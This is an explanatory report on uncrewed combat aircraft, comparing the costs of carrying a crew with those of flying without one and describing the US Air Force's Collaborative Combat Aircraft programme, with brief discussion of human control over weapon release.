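# Combat aircraft without crews: cost, escalation and human control

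## What carrying a crew requires of a combat aircraft

An uncrewed combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with nobody aboard. A person may fly it remotely by radio, software may fly it, or the two may share the flying. Flade (2000), in *Teaching a New Dog Old Tricks*, a paper for the US Army War College, dates the first workable American example to 1971. It was a converted target drone called the Firebee, which could drop two 500-pound bombs. Operators aboard a Hercules transport could control up to eight of them at a time. Interest faded when the Vietnam War ended and returned in the 1990s, when engineers and officers began to add up what it costs to put a pilot in a combat aircraft.

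An aircraft's crew requirements are everything it must have or avoid because people are aboard: the cockpit, life support, means of escape, limits on acceleration and safety standards that protect the crew. The National Research Council's *Uninhabited Air Vehicles* (2000) describes conventional designs as "dominated by the need to accommodate human operators". Training flights and combat rescue add to the cost of carrying a crew, and training is the largest part of that cost.

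### Cockpit, seat and air

Estimates of how much of a fighter exists to support the pilot vary widely. In a paper for a NATO research conference, Lockheed Martin Skunk Works engineer Leland Nicolai put the crew station at about 6 percent of a crewed aircraft's empty weight and 2 percent of its price (AGARD, *Future Aerospace Technology in the Service of the Alliance*, 1997). Bookstaber's *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, an advocacy essay from the same period, attributes up to 40 percent of weight and volume to life support and the equipment the pilot uses to control the aircraft. Flade estimates that the pilot and supporting systems account for 15 percent of payload weight and half the cost of a modern fighter.

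These estimates almost certainly measure different things. Bookstaber took the 40 percent from a trade magazine, and neither he nor Flade gives an itemised breakdown. Nicolai's low figures seem the most reliable, partly because he was arguing for uncrewed aircraft and higher figures would have helped his case.

A cockpit adds weight and also limits the aircraft's shape. The pilot has to see over the nose, which restricts where the engine can go, and the bulge of the canopy adds drag and reflects radar. Without a cockpit, a designer can move the engine to the top of the fuselage and remove the tall tail fin. Bookstaber suggested putting the air intake, exhaust, wheels and bomb doors all on one side, so that the aircraft could roll over after take-off and hide them from the ground.

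The ejection seat is the only item with even an approximate price. Collins Aerospace (2020) announced a US Air Force contract worth up to $700 million to qualify, produce and field a new seat. Trimble's *USAF Orders ACES 5 Ejection Seats For F-15s* reported that this could cover up to 2,906 seats, or about $240,000 each, including qualification work. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the service later reopened bidding for the F-16's seats, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force re-opens competition for select platforms in Next-Generation Ejection Seat program*. Even so, the seat is a small part of the price of a jet fighter.

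The cost of oxygen, cabin pressure and cooling is harder to estimate, because Nicolai does not separate them from the rest of the crew station. Flade puts the ceiling for nearly all crewed aircraft at 50,000 feet because of the effects of low pressure on the people inside. These systems can also fail in ways that are hard to explain. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the "unexplained physiological episodes" that pilots of modern jets suffer. The oxygen generator, tight-fitting equipment, workload and hard turns seem to act together to impair breathing. Removing the crew eliminates these episodes but only some of the need for cooling, because radars and computers must be cooled too.

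### Nine g

Acceleration is measured in g, multiples of ordinary weight. In a hard turn, blood drains towards the pilot's legs, and the pilot loses first vision, which narrows before it fails, and then consciousness. *Effects of training flights of combat jet pilots* reports that trained people without protection tolerate about 5.4 g when the load increases by 1 g per second, and 4.5 g when it increases by 2 g per second. A Eurofighter can increase the load by up to 15 g per second, which leaves no time for the greying of vision that used to serve as a warning.

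An inflatable g-suit, which squeezes the lower body, raises the g-force a pilot can tolerate by about 3 g, according to *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers* (Behm, Lawson and Martin, 2026). A straining technique adds as much as 4 g if the pilot does it properly, keeping the legs and trunk tensed throughout and pushing the breath against a closed throat for three or four seconds at a time, with a quick gasp in between. The working maximum for the next generation of fighters still stays at about 9 g, which Behm and colleagues attribute to the pilot rather than the airframe. A pilot who makes a mistake can black out. A blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, followed by about 16 seconds of confusion, and in one survey of Royal Air Force aircrew 14.8 percent said they had blacked out at least once.

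Advocates in the 1990s expected large gains from removing this limit. Flade cites engineers who thought aircraft could reach 15 to 20 g with existing materials, enough to out-turn enemy missiles as well as fighters. Bookstaber identified the engine as the next limit, because ordinary turbines lose their round shape and fail above 20 g.

There are two reasons to discount the benefit of tighter turns. An airframe that must bear 20 g needs more structure than one that must bear 9 g, so a designer has to trade tighter turns against the lighter airframes and thinner margins that the same advocates promised. Bookstaber also remarks that fighter pilots rarely see the enemy any more, because they aim to shoot from beyond visual range. That makes tight turning mostly a way to dodge missiles. The gain in endurance is less doubtful. With no crew to tire, an aircraft can stay up for days if its fuel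 and machinery allow.

### Safety standards

Engineers call an aircraft "man-rated" when it meets the standards for carrying people. In *Joint Semi-Autonomous Air Weapon System*, a US Navy study presented in October 1997, Schwartz, Millett and colleagues expected an aircraft without that rating to cost less to build and run because it would need smaller safety margins and less testing. They gave no figure for this part of the saving.

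Nicolai assumed that a crewed fighter needs a design life of about 7,000 flying hours, made up of 15 years of training at 30 hours a month, 1,000 hours on deployment and 500 hours of war. Training accounts for nearly four-fifths of that. He proposed building the uncrewed aircraft for only the 500 hours of war.

Uncrewed aircraft must still meet some standard of safety and reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2011) weighs their lower purchase price against their greater tendency to crash, and notes the danger they pose to crewed aircraft in the same airspace. By the time of the National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), even advocates had accepted that a "hobby-shop" approach would not produce a reliable aircraft.

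### Training flights and rescue

Training a fighter pilot costs millions of dollars before the first combat mission. *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (Holling, 2023) reproduces RAND Corporation estimates, in 2018 dollars, of $5.6 million for an F-16 pilot, $10.2 million for an F-35A pilot and $10.9 million for an F-22 pilot. Lieutenant General Gina Grosso told Congress that getting a pilot of the newest fighters ready for a first squadron costs about $11 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The High Cost of the Pilot Shortage*. An experienced pilot also takes years to develop. The US Air Force was short of nearly 1,850 pilots in 2024, 1,142 of them in fighter posts, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025).

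Trained pilots have to keep flying to stay proficient. Bronk (2026), in *Fast-Jet Pilot Training Modernisation Choices*, argues that only live flying can properly build many airmanship skills, so simulators can replace only part of it. To estimate what the flying costs, Nicolai compared the costs, in 1996 dollars, of a squadron of 24 F-16s and a hypothetical squadron of 24 uncrewed strike aircraft.

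| | F-16 squadron | Uncrewed squadron (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime flying hours a year | 8,300 | under 100 |
| Officers | 42 | 30 |
| Enlisted personnel | 307 | 32 |
| Share of development cost | $60 million | $60 million |
| Purchase | $381 million | $310 million |
| Running cost a year | $50.4 million | $5.9 million |
| Ten-year total | $945 million | $429 million |

About $445 million of the $516 million difference comes from running costs, and very little comes from omitting the cockpit. The uncrewed squadron is cheap because its aircraft stay in humidity-controlled storage while their operators practise on simulators, so it burns almost no fuel and needs few mechanics.

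Schwartz and colleagues made a similar estimate with more cautious assumptions. They gave their aircraft a life of 1,000 flying hours, about an eighth of that of a Navy F/A-18, with 200 of those hours for training. They then cut the costs that rise with flying by seven-eighths. These were initial spare parts (2 percent of the life-cycle total) and unit-level supplies, maintenance and support (30 percent). They estimated that this would save 28 percent over the aircraft's life.

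Both estimates are for uncrewed aircraft that nobody had built (measured savings came later, from aircraft such as the Global Hawk), and both assume that the aircraft stay on the ground in peacetime. An air force might well choose to fly them for the sake of readiness, and if it flew them every week, it would lose much of the savings. Nicolai admitted that it would be difficult to have mechanics ready in wartime without paying them in peacetime, and relied on reservists to solve the problem. Bookstaber, though enthusiastic about uncrewed aircraft, observed that commanders usually do not trust a weapon in war if they have not used it in training.

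There are no comparable figures for combat rescue. Flade describes the "elaborate and daring operations" that follow when a crewed aircraft goes down, and gives the recovery of an F-117 pilot from Yugoslavia as an example. He also cites Francis Gary Powers, whom the Soviet Union shot down in 1960, to show how a pilot's capture can harm diplomacy. Flade thinks uncrewed aircraft might let an air force reduce or eliminate its rescue forces, but that only follows if the air force also stops flying crewed aircraft over hostile territory.

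### What stays when the crew goes

A combat aircraft without a crew still needs an engine, sensors, weapons, a runway and people to service them. Avionics, the aircraft's electronics, alone made up 20 to 30 percent of the price of a combat aircraft in Nicolai's AGARD paper. The buyer must also pay for ground control stations and data links, which the Congressional Research Service includes with the aircraft in its definition of what the Pentagon calls an unmanned aerial system.

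In Nicolai's figures, each uncrewed aircraft cost $7 million, less than half the price of an F-16, but each of the squadron's six ground stations cost $13.7 million. The stations and the automated equipment for handling the aircraft on the airfield made up nearly half of the total purchase cost. The number of officers fell only from 42 to 30, because most were pilots in the crewed squadron and remote operators in the uncrewed one.

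### The pilot's other job

Chan and colleagues describe a fighter pilot as "aircraft operator, sensor manager, tactical decision-maker" and physical occupant all at once. Engineers know how to design an aircraft without an occupant. The central difficulty is that someone or something must still make the pilot's decisions, whether that is a person connected by radio, software on board, or a combination of the two.

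An uncrewed aircraft can lose the link to its operators. Bookstaber expected an aircraft that lost contact to circle or turn for home until the signal came back, and wanted a self-destruct mechanism in case it went out of control. People disagreed at the time about how serious the problem was. The National Research Council concluded in 2000 that communications were not a limiting technology, but Larry Birckelbaw, who ran the uncrewed combat aircraft programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called robust, jam-proof communications "the critical issue". Birckelbaw seems to have been right, judging by the widespread jamming since then in Ukraine and even by the council's own figures. One satellite channel that the council proposed for control in wartime resisted jamming very well but carried 2.4 kilobits a second, which was enough for simple commands but far too little for live video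 of a target.

The weaker the link, the more the software has to do alone. The National Research Council graded aircraft from remotely piloted, through semi-autonomous and "quasi-independent", to completely autonomous once programmed, and noted that one aircraft might move between grades during a flight. Most of what the software does along the way, such as holding a course or avoiding a hillside, has nothing to do with killing anyone. The choice to attack does, and there are standard terms for a human's position relative to it:

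- **In the loop:** a human must approve each attack.
- **On the loop:** a human watches and can stop an attack.
- **Out of the loop:** no human can intervene once somebody has activated the system.

US policy has its own legal definitions. The terms above don't specify where the human sits, so an air force can take the crew out of an aircraft without taking human judgment out of the use of force. Nicolai wanted an operator to check images of the target before any weapon was released, and repeated a saying of the time about "removing the pilots body from the vehicle but leaving his head onboard". Bookstaber also required a human to confirm each release.

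Having a crew aboard an aircraft does not necessarily bring human judgment closer to the moment of impact. Flade relates an argument about cruise missiles, some of which are launched from crewed bombers. A human picks the target, but the missile can hit it several hours after launch, without anyone looking at the target again or being able to call the missile back.

### Aircraft that a commander can afford to lose

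Without a crew on board, an aircraft's survival is "strictly an economic and warfighting effectiveness issue", according to Schwartz and colleagues. Designers can therefore make the aircraft expendable, meaning it is built for a single flight, or attritable, meaning it is reusable but cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it.

Whether a reusable uncrewed aircraft is cheaper than cruise missiles depends on its loss rate, the share of sorties (single flights by one aircraft) that end with the aircraft destroyed. Bookstaber compared a $15 million uncrewed aircraft with the two $750,000 cruise missiles that could deliver the same load. If 5 percent of sorties end in a loss, each sortie costs an average of $750,000 in lost aircraft, plus the $100,000 he allowed for flying it. The total of $850,000 is well below the $1.5 million for two missiles, though it leaves out the price of the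 aircraft's bombs.

It is less clear whether a commander would send a $15 million aircraft out on those terms. Schwartz and colleagues expected the first uncrewed combat aircraft to be handled as cautiously as crewed ones, since losing even one would be serious. For an uncrewed aircraft to be attritable, its price must also come down, and fewer other things must depend on getting it back.

Nicolai counted "reduced political sensitivity" among the advantages of uncrewed aircraft, because an enemy has no crew to hold hostage and, in an extreme case, a government could deny that the aircraft was its own. Schwartz and colleagues imagined flying one against an unfamiliar opponent to learn that opponent's strength and intentions. Ideas like these make it easier to start using force. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict, is a separate matter. A government that sends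 uncrewed aircraft more readily might still respond more mildly when one is shot down, so removing the crew could make a crisis either more or less dangerous.

### The forecast for 2016

In an optimistic paper of April 2000, Flade predicted that by 2016 uncrewed aircraft would far surpass the Joint Strike Fighter, the crewed aircraft that became the F-35, and make it obsolete at the start of its service life. The US Air Force then planned to buy 1,763 of the fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scoping Out the New Strike Fighter*. Flade quoted Birckelbaw, who expected an uncrewed aircraft to cost a third as much as the fighter, around $11 million, and another DARPA official, who expected $3 to $5 million. Running costs were predicted to be 75 percent below those of an F-16 squadron. On casualties, Flade relied on two Lockheed Martin managers, who told him or the press that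 the American public would no longer tolerate losing aircrew. Much of this testimony came from people whose job was to develop or sell uncrewed aircraft.

The forecast was wrong. The F-35 entered service with the US Marine Corps in 2015, and Chan and colleagues still used it as their main example of a modern fighter in September 2026. Mature versions of its crewed successors are not yet in service, and Chan and colleagues expect the pilots of those aircraft to command uncrewed ones as well as fly their own. Nicolai was more accurate in 1997, when he called the uncrewed aircraft "a complement to manned aircraft, not a replacement".

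## What removing the crew saved: the Global Hawk and the P-8

The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a jet built for long surveillance flights at high altitude, has flown without a crew since the 1990s, so its costs are a matter of record. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) compares it with the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737 airliner. Conventional wisdom held that leaving out the crew's equipment must make an aircraft cheaper, but the office's own earlier work had left the size of the saving uncertain. The main figures, which Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* reproduces, are these:

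| | Global Hawk (no crew) | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 (projected) |
| Acquisition cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Flying hours per aircraft per year | 945 | 589 (projected) |
| Aircraft destroyed per million flying hours | 23 | 0 |
| Life-cycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |

The Global Hawk cost 22 percent less to acquire than the P-8, and its recurring costs (what the owner pays to keep it in service, such as fuel, maintenance and wages) were 38 percent lower. The Congressional Budget Office put the saving over its whole life at 17 percent, which is lower than both figures, although one would expect it to fall between them.

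### Why 38 percent became 17

The Global Hawk has a shorter life, so its owner has fewer flying hours over which to spread the purchase price. Keating, Kerman and Arthur (2022), in *A Note on Estimating the Relative Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, argue that the usual hourly figures overstate the advantage of uncrewed aircraft because they cover only the variable costs of operating them. Their remedy is to add the purchase price:

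**life-cycle cost per flying hour = (acquisition cost ÷ expected lifetime flying hours) + recurring cost per flying hour**

The expected lifetime is an average that allows for accidents as well as retirement. Working backwards from the office's totals gives about 14,500 hours for a Global Hawk and 24,800 for a P-8:

- **Global Hawk:** $239 million ÷ 14,500 hours = $16,500, plus $18,700 = $35,200 an hour.
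- **P-8:** $307 million ÷ 24,800 hours = $12,400, plus $29,900 = $42,300 an hour.

The Global Hawk is cheaper to buy than the P-8, but its purchase price per hour of use is a third higher. If it lasted as long as the P-8, it would cost about $28,300 an hour, 33 percent less than the P-8.

Crashes account for part of the shorter life. At 23 losses per million flying hours, roughly one Global Hawk in three would crash before it could retire. Assuming a constant crash rate, eliminating crashes would raise the average life to about 17,600 hours and the saving to about 24 percent. By this rough estimate, the saving falls by 5 percentage points because the discount on the purchase price was smaller to begin with, by 9 because of earlier retirement, and by 7 because of crashes. The effect of crashes should shrink, since the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft has fallen over time.

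The P-8 is also an unusually high safety benchmark, because the Navy had not lost one when the office made its comparison. Fighters crash more often than the P-8. *The $100 Billion Question* (2015), a cost study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes three losses per 100,000 flying hours for a crewed naval fighter, based on the F/A-18's accident record. That is 30 per million, slightly worse than the Global Hawk's rate.

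### Surveillance aircraft are not fighters

The P-8's crew work in an airliner cabin, without ejection seats or g-suits, so these figures can't show how much such equipment adds to the cost of a fighter. The P-8 also does a different job from the Global Hawk, hunting submarines, and can carry far more than the Global Hawk's 3,000 pounds of equipment. Acquisition Talk suggests that it would be fairer to compare the crewed E-11A with the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk, because both relay battlefield communications. The P-8's running costs may also look low because the fleet is young, in which case the true saving is larger than 17 percent.

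An aircraft's size and equipment seem to affect its recurring costs much more than whether it carries a crew. The Congressional Budget Office found that the uncrewed, propeller-driven MQ-1 and MQ-9 had recurring costs of roughly $5,000 an hour or less, as did the RC-26, a crewed turboprop. The crewed E-8, a large jet that carries a ground-surveillance radar, cost about $100,000 an hour.

Hourly costs are also hard to compare between services. When Northrop Grumman announced that its Global Hawk cost half as much per hour as the crewed U-2 spy plane, Dragon Lady Today's *THE COST-PER-FLYING HOUR DEBATE* (2015) objected that the Army, Navy and Air Force each calculate the figure differently, and that an office under the Secretary of Defense produces a fourth version. The Pentagon has hired the research organisation RAND to develop a single definition. These differences could affect the comparison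 above, since the Global Hawk belongs to the Air Force and the P-8 to the Navy.

The choice depends on the mission as well as the cost. The Congressional Budget Office considers uncrewed aircraft especially suitable for long or dangerous flights, but says that having people aboard may improve the chance of success on some missions.

### Bringing the aircraft back

An aircraft without a crew doesn't have to return. *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles* (Hamilton, RAND, 2021) examines when it is worth building one that does. It compares two small jets that a larger aircraft launches in flight to serve as decoys or jam radar. Each carries 60 pounds of equipment. The reusable jet costs $496,000, compared with $364,000 for the expendable one, mainly because it needs the range to fly back.

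The reusable jet also needs people to collect it. Hamilton assumed that a crew of two with a truck could recover four aircraft a day, and that each crew member would cost $50,000 a year for 30 years. The crew must be paid for all 30 years even if it works on only one day, because nobody knows when a war will come.

If the system flies only once in those 30 years, the expendable jet costs about $1 million a sortie and the reusable one $2.5 million. The costs are equal at about five uses, and after that the reusable jet is cheaper. This assumes the enemy destroys 1 percent of the reusable jets per sortie. If the loss rate is 25 percent, the break-even point rises only to about eight uses. In a long campaign, the expendable jet is cheaper only if the loss rate stays above about 65 percent.

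Hamilton also tried a mixed fleet for a war in which losses begin at 90 percent on the first day and fall to 1 percent over two weeks. Using expendable jets first and reusable ones later saved almost nothing, because the budget still had to cover recovery crews for 30 years.

Reusing the jets lost its advantage when a C-130 transport had to catch them in midair, because the cost of owning the C-130 outweighed everything else. DARPA paid for the study while it was developing the Gremlin, a small reusable aircraft that a C-130 would recover in midair. DARPA had an interest in a result that favoured reuse but little interest in a finding that C-130 recovery removed the advantage, which makes the study somewhat easier to trust.

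The result is similar for much larger weapons. In an earlier RAND study, *Expendable Missiles vs. Reusable Platform Costs and Historical Data* (2012), Hamilton compared a new stealthy strike aircraft with a converted airliner that fires cruise missiles from a distance. The strike aircraft costs $20 billion to develop and $600 million each to buy, and drops bombs at $50,000 apiece. The airliner costs $5 billion to develop and $100 million each, but uses two $2 million missiles for every strike. The two approaches cost the same in a war of this length:

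**days of war = 3,797 ÷ strikes per day + 5.75**

The first term reflects development costs, which matter less as the number of strikes grows. The second is the time it takes the strike aircraft to repay their higher purchase price. (Hamilton's published inputs actually give a little under 5 days for this term, which does not affect the conclusion.)

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied aircraft delivered about 1,343 weapons a day for 22 days. At that rate, the strike aircraft would have become cheaper than missiles after about nine days. Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, lasted four days at 173 weapons a day, a rate at which missiles would have been cheaper for the first 28 days. Hamilton counted each war separately, which understates the value of an aircraft that might serve in several.

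### A break-even loss rate

For the comparison with cruise missiles, Bookstaber calculated the cost from a given loss rate. The calculation can also be reversed to find the highest loss rate at which a reusable aircraft still makes economic sense. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that an uncrewed aircraft costs $25 million, plus $50,000 per sortie to run, and that each sortie does the work of one $2 million missile.

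**average cost per sortie = (loss rate per sortie × price of aircraft) + running cost**

- **At a 2 percent loss rate:** $500,000 + $50,000 = $550,000.
- **At a 10 percent loss rate:** $2.5 million + $50,000 = $2.55 million.
- **Break-even:** ($2 million − $50,000) ÷ $25 million = 7.8 percent.

The aircraft is cheaper than the missile only if it is destroyed on fewer than about 7.8 percent of sorties. At that rate, an aircraft would last 13 sorties on average, and fewer than half the fleet would survive the first ten.

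The answer depends heavily on price. The Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet made by Kratos, now costs $6 million to $8 million (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). With the other figures unchanged, its break-even loss rate would be between a quarter and a third. Payload matters too. If the $25 million aircraft replaced two missiles on each sortie, its break-even rate would double to about 16 percent.

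These are losses per sortie, mostly to enemy fire, and they are on a different scale from the Global Hawk's accidents, where 23 losses per million flying hours amounts to about 0.05 percent per 20-hour sortie. The formula also counts the cost of an aircraft only when it is lost. That suits an intense war, in which few aircraft last long enough to wear out, but it leaves out the cost of keeping the fleet ready in the years before the war.

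### Flying less in peacetime

The largest predicted savings come from those years. CNAS argued for an uncrewed successor to the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter without claiming any saving on the aircraft itself, because it assumed that the difference in cost between a crewed and an uncrewed version would be negligible. This agrees with Nicolai's finding that the cockpit accounts for little of a fighter's price.

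CNAS estimates that the Navy would need 463 crewed aircraft. Of these, 240 would serve in ten air wings, 89 would train pilots, 49 would be in maintenance depots at any time, and 85 would replace losses over 25 years. Each aircraft in an air wing would fly 31 hours a month. The fleet would cost $81 billion to buy and $118 billion to operate under the middle of CNAS's three price estimates.

Pilots do much of that flying to stay in practice. Software doesn't lose skill without practice, and every copy performs equally well from the start, so CNAS argued that an uncrewed fleet could skip these flights. Its most cautious case changes only the training squadron, which shrinks from 89 aircraft to 16. Fewer aircraft then pass through the depots, and fewer crash. Under CNAS's planning rules, the Navy would need about 100 fewer aircraft in all. CNAS estimated that the Navy would save at least about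 $30 billion over 30 years, and probably more than $100 billion.

CNAS called this a "think piece", and it makes the large assumption that an uncrewed aircraft would be at least as capable as a crewed one. There is some evidence for the claim about training, since Global Hawk operators did all their flight-control training and about 40 percent of their mission training in simulators. But we can't learn from the Global Hawk what happens when a fleet stays on the ground, because surveillance aircraft fly missions in peacetime. Each Global Hawk flew more hours a year than the Navy expected a P-8 to fly.

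Cost per flying hour is also a poor measure for a fleet in storage. An aircraft that flies 50 hours a year will look very expensive per hour, even if it costs much less per year than one that flies 500.

### Crews on the ground

Critics of uncrewed aircraft argue that they still need many people. American Security Project's *The US and its UAVs* (2012) lists ground flight crews, mechanics and the networks that supply intelligence and legal authorisation for strikes. Opponents of the drone programmes argued that the cost of these people, together with more frequent accidents, made drones the more expensive option.

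The staffing figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022) support the first part of the objection. The Air Force assigned 108 people to every four MQ-9 Reapers, or 27 per aircraft. Of the 108, 49 ran the missions remotely and 59 deployed to launch, recover and maintain the aircraft. Maintenance took 61 of the 108, and removing the pilot does little to reduce that work. The research service warned that uncrewed aircraft might need as many people as crewed ones, or more, and that stealthy jets would have their own maintenance demands.

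This doesn't make the aircraft more expensive overall. The Pentagon's operating costs normally include the wages of operators and mechanics, so the Global Hawk's 38 percent advantage should already account for them. Some other figures make uncrewed aircraft look cheaper than they are. The research service cites $652 an hour for the MQ-9 and $8,130 for the crewed A-10C attack jet, but these are the rates one part of the Pentagon charges another to use an aircraft. The MQ-9's rate seems far too low to cover its full cost, given the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of up to about $5,000 an hour.

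The US Air Force now intends to save on flying and staff with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), semi-autonomous jets that will fight alongside crewed fighters. A unit planned for Beale Air Force Base in California will keep the jets ready to deploy but "flown minimally", so it will need substantially fewer people, according to the Air Force's *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, selects Beale AFB* (2025). A spokesperson quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse'* expected staffing "an order of magnitude" below that of a traditional squadron of remotely piloted aircraft.

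The Air Force does not want to keep these aircraft for decades, Losey (2024) reported in *No 30-year-old drone wingmen*. A short life matters less for a fleet that flies little, but it still spreads the purchase price over fewer years. The savings on maintenance are untested. Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads the command that maintains the service's aircraft, said in October 2026 that "we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework for the CCAs" (Harper, 2026, *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*). Her maintenance centre was already about 2,600 people short.

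## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is buying two designs under the CCA programme: the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril, a defence technology company founded in 2017. Prototype names start with a Y, as in YFQ-42A. Both designs are loyal wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed one and take direction from it. The Air Force wants the first CCAs mainly for air-to-air combat, where they would carry extra missiles for fighters such as the F-35A and reduce the risk to aircrews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*.

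### The two aircraft

| | FQ-42A Vengeance | FQ-44A Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | General Atomics | Anduril |
| Origin | Gambit, a family of drones with a common core | A drone for playing the enemy in pilot training |
| First flight | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Missiles | In an internal bay, or outside | Under the wings |
| First live missile shot | November 2026 | July 2026 |

According to public figures, Fury is a small aircraft, about 20 feet long with a 17-foot wingspan and a maximum take-off weight of about 5,000 pounds, roughly a quarter of an F-16's empty weight. It has a single Williams FJ44 engine, a type also used in business jets. Less is known about the FQ-42A's size, engine and acceleration limit, and Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that much about both designs remains unknown.

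These aircraft are small partly because they carry no crew. A 5,000-pound jet would have little room for a pilot and an ejection seat as well as fuel and two missiles. The lack of a crew also helps to explain why the FQ-42A's air intake sits on top of the fuselage, where a cockpit canopy would obstruct it. Engineers in the 1990s had expected that leaving out the crew would give designers this sort of freedom.

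They had also expected uncrewed aircraft to turn much harder than crewed ones, but Fury's published limit is 9 g, the same as a human pilot's. This is probably partly because Blue Force Technologies, a North Carolina company that Anduril bought in 2023, began developing Fury in 2019 to imitate crewed enemy fighters in training.

The two aircraft carry their weapons differently, for reasons unrelated to the lack of a crew. Fury has one attachment point under each wing, so it can carry two AIM-120s, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile. Its nose bay can take a radar, an infrared sensor or jamming equipment, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Begins AIM-120 Beyond Visual Range Missile Integration*. External carriage is simpler to build and leaves more room in the fuselage, but missiles under a wing reflect radar. The FQ-42A can carry its missiles internally, which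 Rogoway thinks could decide whether it survives close to the enemy.

Anduril designed Fury for mass production. More than 90 percent of its components are commercially available, and the company simplified the layout of its Ohio factory, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones*. The choice of commercial parts seems to be mostly about volume and price, since engines like Fury's already power passenger aircraft. The lack of a crew may also make ordinary parts easier to accept, because a failure can't kill a pilot.

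### From $3 million to nearly $30 million

Two Air Force Research Laboratory projects prepared the way for the CCA. The first was the XQ-58 Valkyrie, which Kratos built to test how cheaply an attritable aircraft could be made. It first flew in March 2019, with a target price of about $3 million or less each when bought in quantity. The second was Skyborg, which developed software that engineers could move from one aircraft to another. The software first flew in April 2021 aboard a small Kratos drone called the Mako, and two months later aboard the larger General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger. The Air Force kept the portable software for the CCA but did not keep to the Valkyrie's target price. The Marine Corps is buying its own version of the Valkyrie and expects the first ones in 2029, according to *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production* (Trevithick, 2026).

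The Air Force keeps the price of the CCA classified. Its stated goal is a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million at most. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, said in June 2026 that the programme was meeting or beating that goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Published estimates run from $5 million to $30 million. It is unclear whether Helfrich's claim accounts for the software that directs the aircraft's missions, which the Air Force buys under other contracts.

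A CCA is cheaper than an F-35 mainly because it is smaller and does less. Leaving out the cockpit accounts for little of the difference. If an F-35 costs about $90 million and the crew station makes up 2 percent of the price, as Nicolai estimates, removing it would save about $2 million. Even if the saving were half the cost, as Flade estimates, the price would fall only to $45 million.

Allen and Goldston, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, say the target price has risen from $3 million to between $25 million and $30 million. They fear that the Air Force is "gold-plating" the aircraft with expensive capabilities and will be unable to afford the numbers the programme was meant to provide, Asia Times reports. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Valkyrie was a cheap demonstrator and a CCA has to carry air-to-air missiles into combat alongside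 modern fighters, although asking for a more capable aircraft was still a choice.

General Dale White, who oversees the programme, gave one reason for that choice in March 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'* reports him saying that the Air Force was finding more uses for the aircraft, and that its view of cost was changing because of how much they could do "in lieu of a manned platform". He added that the programme had stayed well within the limit it set early on. The reasoning is sound in that $30 million is a good price for an aircraft that replaces part of an F-35's work. But it also works against attritability, because an air force will pay more for a CCA that can do more of a fighter's work and will then be less willing to lose it.

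### Schedule and quantities

In April 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Anduril had wanted its aircraft to be semi-autonomous from the first flight, and the software delayed that flight by months, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

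This is quick for a combat aircraft. The F-35 took about five years from its development contract to its first flight. Forecast International says Anduril went from a blank sheet to take-off in 556 days, but that count starts in April 2024, the month of the contract, when Fury was already about five years old. General Atomics also started from an existing design. Having no ejection seat or life support to qualify must have saved some time, but starting from existing designs and building simpler aircraft probably saved more.

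The Air Force awarded production contracts on 17 June 2026, four months early. Helfrich said it had invited all five original bidders, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to compete again before it stayed with the two whose prototypes were flying. The contracts cover three batches, and each company's share will depend partly on how quickly it can deliver. Trevithick argues that buying both designs reduces risk and gives the Air Force aircraft with different strengths.

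The planned quantities have changed several times:

| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 100 ordered or delivered in the first phase, and 1,000 to 2,000 in the long term |
| March 2026 | First-phase total under review |
| April 2026 | More than 150 before fiscal year 2031 |
| June 2026 | More than 150 by the end of the decade, and about 1,000 eventually |
| September 2026 | 500 by 2032 |

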